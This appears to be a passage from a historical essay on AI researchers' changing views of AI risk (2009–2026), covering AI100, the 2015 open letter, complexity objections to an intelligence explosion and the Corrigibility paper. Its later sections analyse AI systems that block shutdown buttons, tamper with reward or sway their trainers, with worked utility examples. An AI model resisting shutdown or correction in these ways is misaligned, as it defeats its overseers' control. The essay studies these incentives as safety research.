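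The other comment, from Vinge, was friendlier than the chairs might have expected from his 1993 essay. He agreed with two points in particular. The first was that AI research is only part of a very large human undertaking, with demand for better computing, communication and automation coming from almost every direction. If so, guidelines from a society of AI researchers could influence only a fraction of the work. The second was the importance of better software and hardware for collaboration, which the chairs had listed among the shorter-term challenges. Vinge thought that these tools, along with continued discussion, were the most important means of getting a good outcome.

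Vinge did not comment on the panel's scepticism, but he said the singularity was very different from climate change because it was only partly about avoiding disaster. He said nobody needed to make lonely appeals for help, since more and more people would join the effort, "mostly for happy reasons". He was right that many more people would work on making machines capable, but that does not mean enough of them would work on keeping the machines safe. In 1993 Vinge himself had argued that competition would favour the more dangerous models.

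### "What If We Succeed?"

Four years after the panelists presented their findings at IJCAI in Pasadena, the August 2013 IJCAI in Beijing included a 90-minute session on the same question, entitled "What If We Succeed?". Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook, organised and chaired it. The speakers were Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath; Henry Kautz, AAAI's president from 2010 to 2012; Sebastian Thrun, who had sat on the 2009 panel; and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bryson (2013) described the session from memory later that month in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*. Sandberg's inclusion was a change from 2009, when AAAI had invited nobody from the circles that took an intelligence explosion most seriously.

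The speakers argued about whether humanity ever faces existential threats. People predict the apocalypse far more often than mass destruction happens, but whole cultures, languages and species have disappeared. One optimist, whom Bryson left unnamed, replied that such disasters had only ever hit some people. "Groups are getting bigger," Bryson answered. In other words, if the world is becoming one connected group, past disasters that spared most of humanity are a poor guide to future ones.

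Bryson recalled that when an audience member asked what the speakers recommended, Russell wanted AI researchers to think hard and organise themselves as scientists had over biological weapons in Nixon's time. He hoped they would do better than the physicists had. The panel's chairs had also compared AI with biology, but to explain why AI researchers were in less of a hurry. Bryson made a narrower recommendation, that designers should not make human-like AI sensitive to social status, as all evolved social animals must be. Without that sensitivity, she thought, a machine would neither suffer from being subordinate nor want to dominate. Thrun was extremely optimistic and perhaps wanted people not to be afraid.

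Bryson did not record what Kautz argued, so Kautz's appearance shows only that a recent AAAI president thought the subject worth discussing in public. The hall was full on a Friday afternoon, after the last contributed talk, and fuller than for many plenary lectures.

### From a one-year panel to a hundred-year study

Horvitz had meanwhile concluded that the 2009 panel's format was too small for its subject, writing in his 2014 framing memo that many of the opportunities and concerns would not be easy to address "in a single setting". He proposed a hundred-year programme with an archive that later generations could build on. He approached colleagues at Stanford early in 2014, and in June the university accepted the proposal, which became the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). On its website, AI100 also traces its origin to the AAAI panel and to questions too large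 for one study.

Horvitz chose a university because he thought it would be the most stable and nurturing host. He also cited Stanford's strength in ethics, philosophy, psychology, law, medicine and neuroscience, disciplines that AAAI's panel had mostly lacked. He did not criticise AAAI, but a society that changes its president every two years is poorly suited to running so long a project, as the panel's missing final report suggests.

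In Horvitz's design, a Standing Committee with rotating membership runs the study, and a Stanford faculty director handles administration. Every five years the committee recruits a separate Study Panel, which works for about a year, then publishes a report and presents it in public. The committee can set the panel's terms of reference and commission special studies between the main ones. It also remains available to discuss the findings afterwards, which nobody at AAAI had a standing duty to do after 2009. The AI Index, a widely used annual collection of AI statistics, began as an idea within AI100, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which now also administers AI100.

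The first round went roughly to plan. The committee defined the charge in the summer of 2015, the panel began work that autumn, and its report, AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), came out in September 2016. Much of the old panel was involved. Grosz chaired the Standing Committee, whose seven members also included Horvitz, Mackworth and Mitchell. Peter Stone chaired the seventeen-member Study Panel, which included Etzioni, Kraus, Parkes and Tambe. This time there was also an economist, Erik Brynjolfsson, and a law professor, Ryan Calo. The panelists thanked Grosz for mediating between "two large, very passionate committees", so the arrangement evidently caused some friction.

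AI100 kept the 2009 panel's members more fully than its balance of topics. The committee asked the first Study Panel to consider life in a typical North American city up to 2030, which put military uses of AI outside its scope. This narrow focus kept the work manageable but left little room for long-term risk.

### Loss of control in Horvitz's memo

Horvitz's own plan had been broader. His 2014 memo lists eighteen topics for future panels, including the loss of control of AI systems. He noted that scientists as well as novelists had raised this possibility, which the interim report had not made clear. He distinguished a slow, insidious path to uncontrollable machines from a faster one towards a singularity, and asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about, and what people could do in advance to make them less likely. He and Selman had reported overall scepticism in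 2009, but he now presented the matter as an open research question.

He still wrote about it partly as a problem of public feeling. He wrote that anxieties need to be addressed "even if they are unwarranted", and that studies could reduce them by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by suggesting how to make them less likely. He did not mention that a study might find the danger real and the remedies inadequate, which ought to make people more anxious. Elsewhere in the list he asked how films and stories feed fears of superintelligence, and how premature anxiety might slow or stop useful research.

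Unwarranted fear does real damage, and the memo rightly calls for honest study, the best cure for it. The memo's weakness is how Horvitz compared the stakes. He thought that delays in using AI, in hospitals for example, led to deaths, and that this problem would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some had voiced. He was probably right about the applications available in 2014. Over the long term, though, he was weighing a fairly certain and recurring loss against an uncertain and possibly permanent one, and he offered no estimate of the second loss.

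### The 2016 report: "no cause for concern"

The first Study Panel was firmer than Horvitz had been. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panelists wrote that nobody had built machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own, and that nobody was likely to do so in the near future. They also said there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

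The claim about imminence was reasonable in 2016, and most people who worried about superintelligence would have agreed with it. The claim about lasting goals is more useful than anything in the interim report because it gives readers a feature to watch for. McAllester relied on the same feature in 2024 when he judged the leading models safe. The claim that superhuman robots are probably impossible is by far the strongest, and it goes beyond what the 2009 panel had said. The 2016 panelists contrasted it with the fictions of films and novels, but gave no reason for it in the overview where it appears. A "race of superhuman robots" is also easier to dismiss than Good's machine, which needs no body.

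The panelists also warned that if society met AI mainly with fear and suspicion, it would make mistakes that slowed the technology or drove it underground, which would hinder work on safety. The argument resembles Vinge's objection to bans. Even if it is correct, it is a reason to be careful about how people respond to a risk, and it does not make the risk smaller.

The report's description of AI soon became outdated. The panelists knew of no general-purpose AI, and they wrote that each application typically took years of specialised research. This was accurate in 2016, and it supported their calm about the future, since a field of separate, hand-built tools has no obvious route to a machine that can do everything. To its credit, the Standing Committee hoped that later panels would learn from the report's failures as well as its successes.

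### The 2021 and 2026 reports

The second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, came out in September 2021 (Smith, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released*, 2021). Its chair, Michael Littman of Brown University, told The Brown Daily Herald that public discussion had moved from excitement about AI to concern over whether people used it equitably and ethically (*AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence*, 2021). The concern he described was about near-term risk from systems people were already using, not superintelligence.

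In text that Stanford University published, the 2021 panelists described themselves as firmly rooted in AI and presented their "insider's" perspective as one of the study's two distinctive strengths. Five years later, their successors were less sure that this perspective helped with forecasting. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, who chaired the third panel, gave a talk on the new report at Stanford in November 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) announced that he would ask why the field's own insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. Scaling means training this neural network design, which underlies modern language models, with ever more data and computing power. According to hpd's *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden* (2026), Iyad Rahwan, another member of the third panel, thought that the 2021 report had been very positive about the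 potential for rapid progress but had still missed an important development.

This matters for the 2009 panel, whose authority also rested on its members' knowledge of the research. The 2021 panelists underestimated a method that already existed, though they were looking only a few years ahead, while the 2009 panelists were judging something much further off, with no method to examine.

The third report appeared on 10 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, described a panel of twelve that included Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker. Wooldridge said that since 2021 powerful general-purpose tools had gone from speculation to everyday reality, the reverse of what the 2016 panel had found. The main findings now include military AI, which the first panel had left out, and cybersecurity, where criminals can abuse AI and powerful systems might themselves cause harm.

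*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the twelve takeaways in full, including one that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". The chairs of the 2009 panel had traced public fears partly to science fiction, and the 2016 panelists had begun their overview by calling the frightening portrayals in films and novels fictional. So AI100's own authors were among those who had once seen the risks that way. The takeaway does not name the risks, however, and should not be read as an endorsement of Good's argument.

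The panelists also concluded that scaling had driven the chief advances in generative AI but was running into limits, because new high-quality data was becoming scarce and computing power for the leading models cost too much. This evidence of diminishing returns supports scepticism about the intelligence explosion Good predicted, but it concerns only one way of improving AI. The panel expected the next phase to depend more on smarter algorithms and on giving models more time to reason. Finding smarter algorithms is the kind of design work Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would do better than people, so the returns on that work are now the ones to measure when testing his prediction.

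## How AAAI's leaders changed their position in 2015

By the time AI100's first panel began work in the autumn of 2015, the people who had led AAAI's own panel were already talking about long-term risk differently. The slides in which Selman recalled the lack of urgency at Asilomar are the clearest record of the change. He presented them on 4 January 2015 in San Juan, Puerto Rico, at a conference run by the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation that aims to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm.

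### Selman in Puerto Rico

The guest list was broader than Asilomar's. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Selman as a speaker alongside Bostrom, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". Vinge and Yudkowsky were on the discussion panel. Horvitz and Selman helped organise the conference, and Thomas Dietterich, who had become AAAI's president, took part in a session on law and ethics.

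Selman said that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds since 2009, because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. His main reason was that machines were starting to see and hear. For decades researchers had written programs for planning, search and reasoning that needed a description of their surroundings as input, and usually nothing could supply one. Even Stanley, the self-driving car that Thrun's team raced in 2005, drove "blind", as Selman put it. Once perception worked, engineers could connect it to these older methods, so one advance could make many of them usable.

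He also pointed to deep learning, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He admitted that the field had not predicted deep learning's success and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. Google, Facebook and Baidu were also investing on a scale new to the field.

Selman cited no survey, so "a good fraction" is only his impression. He also acknowledged that machines still lacked common sense. His example was a sentence about a large ball that crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", where a person knows at once that "it" is the table.

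He saw no consensus on what to do. He now acknowledged that the biologists of 1975 had been able to contain or ban their risky experiments, while AI researchers could not. He and Horvitz had left out this difference in 2009. He thought researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but not the underlying technologies, because face recognition already existed and self-driving cars needed autonomy.

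Selman therefore preferred safeguards inside the systems. One was a provable constraint on behaviour, though he noted that new environments are difficult to describe in advance. The other was a separate AI module that monitors a running system. He did not discuss how the module would detect bad behaviour in a system more capable than itself.

### The open letter and its research priorities

A week later, on 11 January, the conference's organisers and many others released an open letter, according to World Book's *Scientists and Tech Leaders Warn of Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2015). *AI Magazine* printed it that winter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), when it had nearly 7,000 signatures. Stuart Russell signed first, followed by Dietterich, Horvitz, Selman and Francesca Rossi, who was president of IJCAI and co-chair of a new AAAI committee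 on the impact and ethics of AI. Boden, Etzioni, Mackworth, Mitchell and Parkes also signed early, so at least eight of the 2009 panel's 25 members signed the letter. Vinge, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hibbard also signed.

The letter is milder than its reputation and does not mention superintelligence or extinction. The signatories wrote that AI research had mostly been neutral about how its techniques were used, and they wanted more work on making capable systems "robust and beneficial". They named the 2009 panel as an earlier effort with the same motive.

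Michael Littman, who later chaired AI100's second panel, objected that the letter did harm anyway. In *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future (Op-Ed)*, he complained that the press was treating the phrase "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" as an admission that researchers might be creating something uncontrollable. He was right about the headlines, but the phrase states an ordinary, minimal engineering requirement.

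A longer paper of the same title by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) gives the details, and the letter's signatories endorsed it as a list of examples. It covers economics, law and ethics as well as computer science, but its technical core is four kinds of research, each with a short-term and a long-term part.

*Verification*, which the 2009 panel had also wanted, produces theorems of the form "if the environment satisfies the assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies the requirements ψ". Engineers had already verified an entire operating-system kernel this way, but a robot works in surroundings its designers only partly know, and a learning system changes after they finish it. The long-term problem concerns systems that rewrite themselves. Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently powerful formal system from proving in a straightforward way that a similar system is reliable,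 so a machine could not simply prove that its successor's reasoning was sound. Russell and colleagues did not know whether anyone could overcome this obstacle.

*Validity* is the question of whether the verified system is the one people wanted. A proof does not protect people if the assumption φ is false in the real world or if ψ was the wrong requirement. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt. No proof can show that ψ captures what people want, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against. The paper also raised the long-term concern that a very capable system trained by reward might seize control of the reward signal. It called for research into possible remedies, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which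 a system infers people's preferences from their behaviour.

*Security* means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system. For very capable systems, the paper also considers defending against attacks by the system itself, perhaps with a container designed alongside the AI.

The remaining question, *control*, was whether people could still correct a system they had built wrongly. In the short term, this meant handing a vehicle over smoothly to its driver. In the long term, a system that chooses the best actions for a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot finish the task if it is off. It may gather resources for similar reasons. The paper called for work on corrigible systems, which don't resist when their makers correct them or shut them down.

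They justified the long-term half by comparing it to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. They argued that the research was worthwhile if there was a non-negligible chance of building AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks, and they doubted that anyone could confidently call that chance negligible. As an example of a mistaken expert, they cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. One expert's mistake proves little, and the insurance comparison is imperfect because insurers know how often houses burn down, while there is no similar record for AI. But the argument is sound for a modest research budget.

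Russell and colleagues quoted the 2009 panel in support. They kept its "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and its call for research, and marked a cut between the two where the panel had also expressed scepticism about a singularity and large-scale loss of control. The quotation still showed that the panel was sceptical, but it made the panel's secondary recommendation look like its main one.

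### "Science fiction" in January

On 26 January, two weeks after the letter, the Computing Community Consortium published the opening of a guest post by AAAI's president and a former president. In *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) introduced the fear of superintelligence as one of the "anxieties" that new technologies naturally generate. They then described three risks: programming errors, cyberattacks, and systems that follow instructions too literally. They also wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact".

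Horvitz was just as firm in a BBC interview, *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*. He said of losing control of some kinds of intelligence, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." Both men had by then signed the open letter. The letter did not mention superintelligence, so signing it was consistent with thinking superintelligence a fantasy.

The post started an argument on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about superintelligence. The thread's author agreed to change its title after complaints, and it is now called *(misleading title removed)*. The author made three objections. First, Dietterich and Horvitz had called the problem of literal-minded machines "not a new problem", as if that made it easy, but their remedies required common sense and self-monitoring far beyond the systems of the time. Second, they had not considered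 that superintelligence might make control a fundamentally harder problem. Third, they probably did not believe superintelligence was possible, in which case no argument about control would persuade them.

One commenter replied that the quotation stopped mid-paragraph and left out the next sentences, in which Dietterich and Horvitz said that a great deal of work remained and that nobody should put AI in charge of dangerous systems without a high degree of assurance. Another pointed out that the two men were the second and third signatories of the open letter, and read the post as telling the public not to panic because researchers were working on safety. The post's author answered that researchers did not have the problem under control and that nobody in mainstream academic AI was working on superintelligence. The commenter replied that a researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research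 Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, had just presented one of its open problems at an AAAI workshop.

The complaint about the quotation was fair, but the missing sentences concern the three near-term risks, and restoring them does not change the dismissal of doomsday scenarios. The author overstated the case by claiming that no mainstream academic worked on the problem, since Russell was the lead author of a paper on it.

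### The October article

In March Dietterich was still using the same phrase. He told Stauth (2015), in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*, that AI's risks were getting "long-overdue attention", but he considered self-aware machines trying to exterminate people more science fiction than fact. By October the phrase had gone. That month he and Horvitz published *Rise of Concerns About AI* in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the larger computing society. Much of it reworked the January post:

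| Subject | January post | October article |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Programming errors, cyberattacks, literal-minded systems | The same, plus shared control and economic effects |
| Superintelligence | Doomsday scenarios are closer to science fiction | The risk may be "very small and far in the future", but needs deeper study |
| Dangerous systems | No AI control without a high degree of assurance | Work to ensure safe behaviour; confidence that systems can survive large cyberattacks |
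| Models for further study | Joint work by industry and academia | Also the 2009 panel and AI100 |

The third row shows one respect in which the article became less cautious. It replaced January's flat prohibition with a general duty to work on safety, and kept a firm precondition only for cyberattacks.

The five classes of risk in October were these:

1. Bugs. Engineers need ways to guarantee that learned systems behave properly, including in situations nobody foresaw. Dietterich and Horvitz suggested a second process that continually checks the system's actions against its designers' intentions.
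2. Cyberattacks. An attacker can corrupt a system's training data, or the preferences written into it, as well as its code.
3. The "Sorcerer's Apprentice". A self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible might drive at 125 mph. (In January it had done 300 mph and run over pedestrians.) Systems must work out what people mean, and ask when unsure.
4. Shared autonomy. This is the handover problem that Tambe's group had raised in 2009.
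5. Socioeconomic impacts. Automation may be partly responsible for the gap between growth in output per person and in median wages, and computer scientists cannot solve this alone.

Dietterich and Horvitz placed many of the stories about runaway superintelligence in the third class, treating them as cases of badly instructed machines. This simplification is useful but leaves out the control problem that Russell and colleagues had described. Stopping a badly instructed car makes it harmless, but a capable system with a bad instruction may have a reason to prevent people from stopping it. Dietterich and Horvitz asked for systems that are "always open for feedback" but did not discuss why a system might resist it.

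In 2015 Dietterich and Horvitz still put the five near-term classes of risk first. But they now also wanted deeper study of how superintelligence, or any other route, could lead to "even temporary losses of control", and if the risk proved significant, the field would have to adopt safety practices to reduce it. They asked for a two-way conversation with the public, whereas the chairs in 2009 had proposed explaining to the public why scientists were comfortable. Their estimate of the probability had apparently changed very little, and the main change was in what they thought a low estimate entitled researchers to do. Older habits persisted elsewhere, as when Linn presented the article for Microsoft Research in *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns* and added fear to the list of risks.

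### The objection from computational complexity

Unlike the 2009 report, the October article also gave a technical reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that a process in which machines design ever more intelligent machines "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size.

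They gave the argument in one sentence, but Dietterich (2015) spelled it out in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*. He wrote that virtually all interesting reasoning problems are NP-hard, including planning under many constraints, finding the best strategy in a game and proving theorems. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem whose answers are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Dietterich assumed that the computation needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

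If the time needed to solve a problem doubles with each item added, such as each extra delivery on a route, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, and one a million times faster only about twenty more. If each generation of machines were twice as fast as the last, it could handle just one more item. This is a reason to doubt the weak step in Good's argument, since a long series of real improvements might add up to little.

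The limit applies to the worst case, however. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, every fast method fails on some instances of an NP-hard problem, but those may not be the instances people care about. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh 2016) raises the same objection but concedes that much of AI consists of finding rules of thumb for problems that are intractable in the worst case. Theorem proving, an example from Dietterich's own list, is as hard in general as it was in 2015, yet in October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results that an AI had produced.

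A machine can also settle for a good answer instead of the best one. Walsh had a stronger reply here, that for some problems even a good approximation is too hard to compute. One of those 2026 results, an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture described in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), supports him. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard.

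Another difficulty is that people face the same limits. Littman argued that the human mind gets by because "we cheat", building simplified models of the world and reasoning about those. He meant this as an argument against an intelligence explosion, but a machine could cheat too, with better models. (He also mistakenly gave factoring large numbers as an example of an NP-complete problem, which nobody has shown it to be.) *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, makes the related point that a system could be superintelligent without solving impossible problems. Its other suggestion, that quantum computers might escape the limits, is weaker. Aaronson warns in his blog's motto that quantum computers won't solve hard problems instantly by trying every solution at once.

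Finally, a ceiling on intelligence may be very high. Walsh himself saw no reason to think that human intelligence was near the limit, or that the limit was far beyond it. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a growth curve that must eventually flatten can still rise explosively first, and that if it flattens many orders of magnitude above its start, the explosive stage is the part that matters to the people living through it.

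Dietterich and Horvitz similarly conceded that nobody had done formal work to explore the possibility in depth, and that machines redesigning themselves might still make "significant jumps in competencies". They added that a system with access to weapons or financial markets could be dangerous without being particularly intelligent. Given these concessions, complexity is a reason to doubt unlimited growth, but it does little to show that people will keep control.

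### What a machine would have to do

Dietterich's essay is more useful than the slogan about complexity because he set out four things a system would have to do, over and over, to produce an explosion:

1. Run experiments, since reasoning alone rarely extends knowledge outside mathematics and parts of physics.
2. Discover new "simplifying structures", regularities that let an algorithm avoid the exponential cost.
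3. Design new hardware and algorithms that use them.
4. Give the new designs autonomy and resources, so that they can do the same.

Complexity enters at the second step. Dietterich acknowledged that an explosion could happen if machines kept finding such structures, or if the prevailing understanding of complexity was wrong. Both conditions look less remote than they did in 2015. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of work by an unreleased OpenAI model, lists 73 papers in theoretical computer science, including faster methods for multiplying matrices and whole numbers. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), describes an AI disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that the standard NP-hard logic puzzle takes exponential time to solve.

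The disproof does not make NP-hard problems easy, because the computing time can still grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. But it means that this puzzle has methods whose computing time doubles only with every hundred added variables, or every thousand, or any number you choose. With doubling every hundred, a computer a thousand times faster can handle about a thousand more variables instead of ten. 杨 cautions that turning the result into usable algorithms will take much more research.

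Economists now ask how fast such discoveries get harder to make. In one of the models Ord discusses, a fixed stock of computers runs AI researchers, and *A* measures how efficiently they run. Efficiency grows at a rate proportional to *A* raised to the power 1 + λ − β. λ is at most 1 and falls when researchers duplicate each other's work, while β rises as ideas become harder to find. If λ is larger than β, progress in the model speeds up without limit. If β is larger, growth is slower than exponential. The complexity objection amounts to claiming that β is large, and researchers can try to measure β. Ord adds that for growth to approach infinity in a finite time, each round of improvement would also have to take less and less time, approaching zero. He thinks this makes such growth harder to achieve than recent models suggest.

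Dietterich's first step has become a separate objection. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) summarises the sceptics' argument that testing new ideas eventually requires experiments that use a great deal of computing power, so extra machine researchers would soon be waiting for computers.

Dietterich considered only the fourth step dangerous. He knew of no system that had taken it, but he could not rule out an explosion if one did. In the video accompanying *Rise of Concerns About AI*, the October article in Communications of the ACM, he rejected the idea that intelligence explodes once it reaches a threshold, as if enough "smartonium" in one place would start a chain reaction. The two statements are compatible because in the video he was denying that an explosion could happen by accident.

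His remedy was to limit the resources that an automated designer can give to its creations. He thought this easy in practice, because engineers do it every day when they test new devices. It is easy during a test, which ends when the engineer is satisfied, but less clearly so for a product whose owner profits from giving it more freedom. McAllester, his colleague on the 2009 panel, later expected companies and armies to give their systems more freedom.

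## AAAI's ethics workshops and robustness agenda, 2015–2017

Dietterich proposed limiting a runaway machine's resources, which works only while people can still impose limits. On 25 January 2015, two weeks after the open letter, AAAI held a one-day workshop on AI and ethics at its annual conference in Austin, Texas. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented a paper there on why a capable machine might resist its makers' attempts to correct it, and why this is hard to prevent. The next day, Dietterich and Horvitz published their post dismissing doomsday scenarios.

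### Fourteen papers in Austin

Workshop organisers were due a decision by 1 July 2014, according to the call for proposals that wong (2014) posted to a mailing list as *Workshops at the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence*. The workshop had accepted MIRI's paper by October, according to MIRI's *New paper*. The open letter therefore did not bring the workshop about, and AAAI had probably made room for the subject half a year before its leaders changed how they talked about it. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales edited the proceedings, according to dblp's *AAAI Workshop* bibliography.

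Ethics was a theme of the whole conference. *A Summary of the Twenty-Ninth AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Morris, Koenig and colleagues, 2015) describes a debate on autonomous weapons between Ron Arkin and Stephen Goose, moderated by Dietterich. The conference also included a tutorial on technological unemployment and an invited talk on what people will do if machines can do almost any work.

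Nine of the fourteen workshop papers listed in AAAI's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* were about systems that existed or seemed close, or about their social effects. Their topics included robots that face moral conflicts, whether a program may lie to persuade someone, the future of work, and teaching ethics through science fiction. The other five, including papers by the physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and by Bill Hibbard, dealt with the aims and control of much more capable machines. The organisers of AAAI's 2005 symposium had rejected Hibbard's paper on superintelligent machines, but ten years later he had a full place on the programme. His *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* was about machines that might get reward by tampering with whatever produces it. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied a related problem in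 *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. A machine that is still learning its values from people already acts on the values it has, so it may have a reason to influence what they teach it.

*1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (University of Liverpool, 2015), a speaker's account, reports that nearly all the talks used the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The speakers added a computer that advises the person at the lever. They asked whether the computer may lie about who is on the track or promise the person that they will be a hero, and what makes people trust a machine so much that they stop using their own judgement. Michael and Susan Anderson, who had edited the 2005 symposium, asked how many doses of medicine a home-care patient must miss before a robot should tell a nurse.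 Their program learned from a board of ethicists, and they compared its decisions and explanations with the board's.

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Alan Winfield put the ethics in a separate layer that filters a robot's options. In their example, a person is about to fall into a hole. The filter discards every option in which the robot keeps out of the way, because the person would fall, so the robot deliberately bumps into the person. They then used model checking, an automatic search through the states a program can reach, to prove that the filter works as its programmer intended. The 2009 panel had wanted this kind of verification, but the proof covers only the filter and cannot show that the programmer's priorities were right.

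The audience doubted that ethics could stay in a separate layer once situations became more complicated. Many of the researchers preferred a single utility function, a formula that scores every option so the machine can choose the highest-scoring one. The Liverpool speaker pointed out that, under this design, a machine still in training may avoid situations in which its human trainer would make it choose a lower-scoring option. The speaker cited *Corrigibility* as the paper investigating this problem.

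### The shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) starts from the fact that programmers normally fix a bug by stopping the program and changing it. This is harder with a machine that plans how to maximise a utility function. Besides the reason to avoid being switched off that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had described, such a machine has a reason to keep its present function, even if it understands that its makers intended a different goal. It judges the change by its present function, and by that standard the change is bad.

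"Corrigibility" defines a *corrigible* system as one that accepts correction and shutdown, does not deceive its makers, reports or repairs broken safety measures, and preserves its makers' control over any new systems it builds. I. J. Good had written in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine must be docile, and the definition was an attempt to say what docility would consist of.

"Corrigibility" argues against adding penalties for deception or for blocking an off switch. A machine with a reason to deceive would search for kinds of deception that the penalty doesn't cover, and the paper argues that any program running such a search is dangerous even if it finds nothing. It compares the penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

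To make the problem precise, they reduced it to three steps. The machine acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the machine acts again. The programmers have written a normal utility, *N*, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown utility, *S*, which rewards switching off safely. The task is to combine them into one function that meets five requirements:

1. The machine shuts down if the programmers press the button.
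2. It has no incentive to stop them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to make somebody else press it.
4. It builds other machines, or new versions of itself, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects it pursues *N*.

The obvious way to combine *N* and *S*, using *N* if nobody presses the button and *S* if somebody does, can lead the machine to block the button. Suppose that normal work is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 0, that the programmers will press the button half the time, and that blocking the button reduces the value by 1. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, while blocking it has an expected value of 10 − 1 = 9.

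Raising the machine's reward for shutting down helps only within narrow limits. If shutdown is worth *x*, leaving the button alone is worth 5 + *x*/2. The machine still blocks the button if *x* is below 8. If *x* is above 10, the machine does best by pressing the button itself, because shutdown is worth more than work. A machine that couldn't reach the button might do deliberate harm so that its makers would press it. Values from 8 to 10 are safe here only because blocking the button reduces the machine's reward. Otherwise, only a value of exactly 10 would be safe. Even that value would soon be out of date, because the worth of normal work changes while the machine operates. Soares and colleagues gave the example of a machine that wins the lottery and then has much more to lose from shutdown.

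They therefore used a method that Armstrong had devised, called utility indifference. It adds a correction term to the shutdown utility, and the term depends on the machine's first action, *a*:

*f*(*a*) = (expected *N* if nobody presses, given *a*) − (expected *S* if somebody presses, given *a*)

The first part of the term makes up for the work the machine loses by shutting down, and the second part cancels whatever it would have gained from the shutdown itself. In the example, the term is 10 − 0 = 10, so leaving the button alone now has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 10) = 10. Blocking the button still gives 9, so the machine leaves it alone.

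Soares and colleagues proved that this works generally for actions of the kind in the example. The machine will not give up any reward, however small, just to change the chance that somebody presses the button. If somebody does press it, the machine shuts down, because the term is fixed by then and the machine does best by earning the reward for switching off.

### What the correction term leaves unsolved

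The fourth requirement, that the machine should build only obedient machines, is not met at all. Suppose the machine is writing software for heavy construction equipment, and making the equipment obey the shutdown button would reduce the value of normal work from 10 to 9.99. Without this feature, a shutdown would be a disaster with a value of −1,000. If the machine includes the feature, the correction term is 9.99 and a shutdown is worth 9.99 in total. If it leaves the feature out, the term rises to 1,010 and a shutdown is worth 10 in total. The machine therefore leaves the feature out to gain 0.01, because the term cancels out the harm from the shutdown.

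The method also leaves the machine some reasons to press the button. Suppose the machine will toss a coin, and normal utility is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it does nothing else, its expected utility is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay up only on heads, so the expected normal utility *given that the button isn't pressed* would be 10. The correction term gives the machine the same 10 after a press. Its expected utility is therefore 10 whichever way the coin lands, so it builds the arm. Likewise, if somebody had already built an arm that pressed the button on heads, the machine would have a reason to take it apart.

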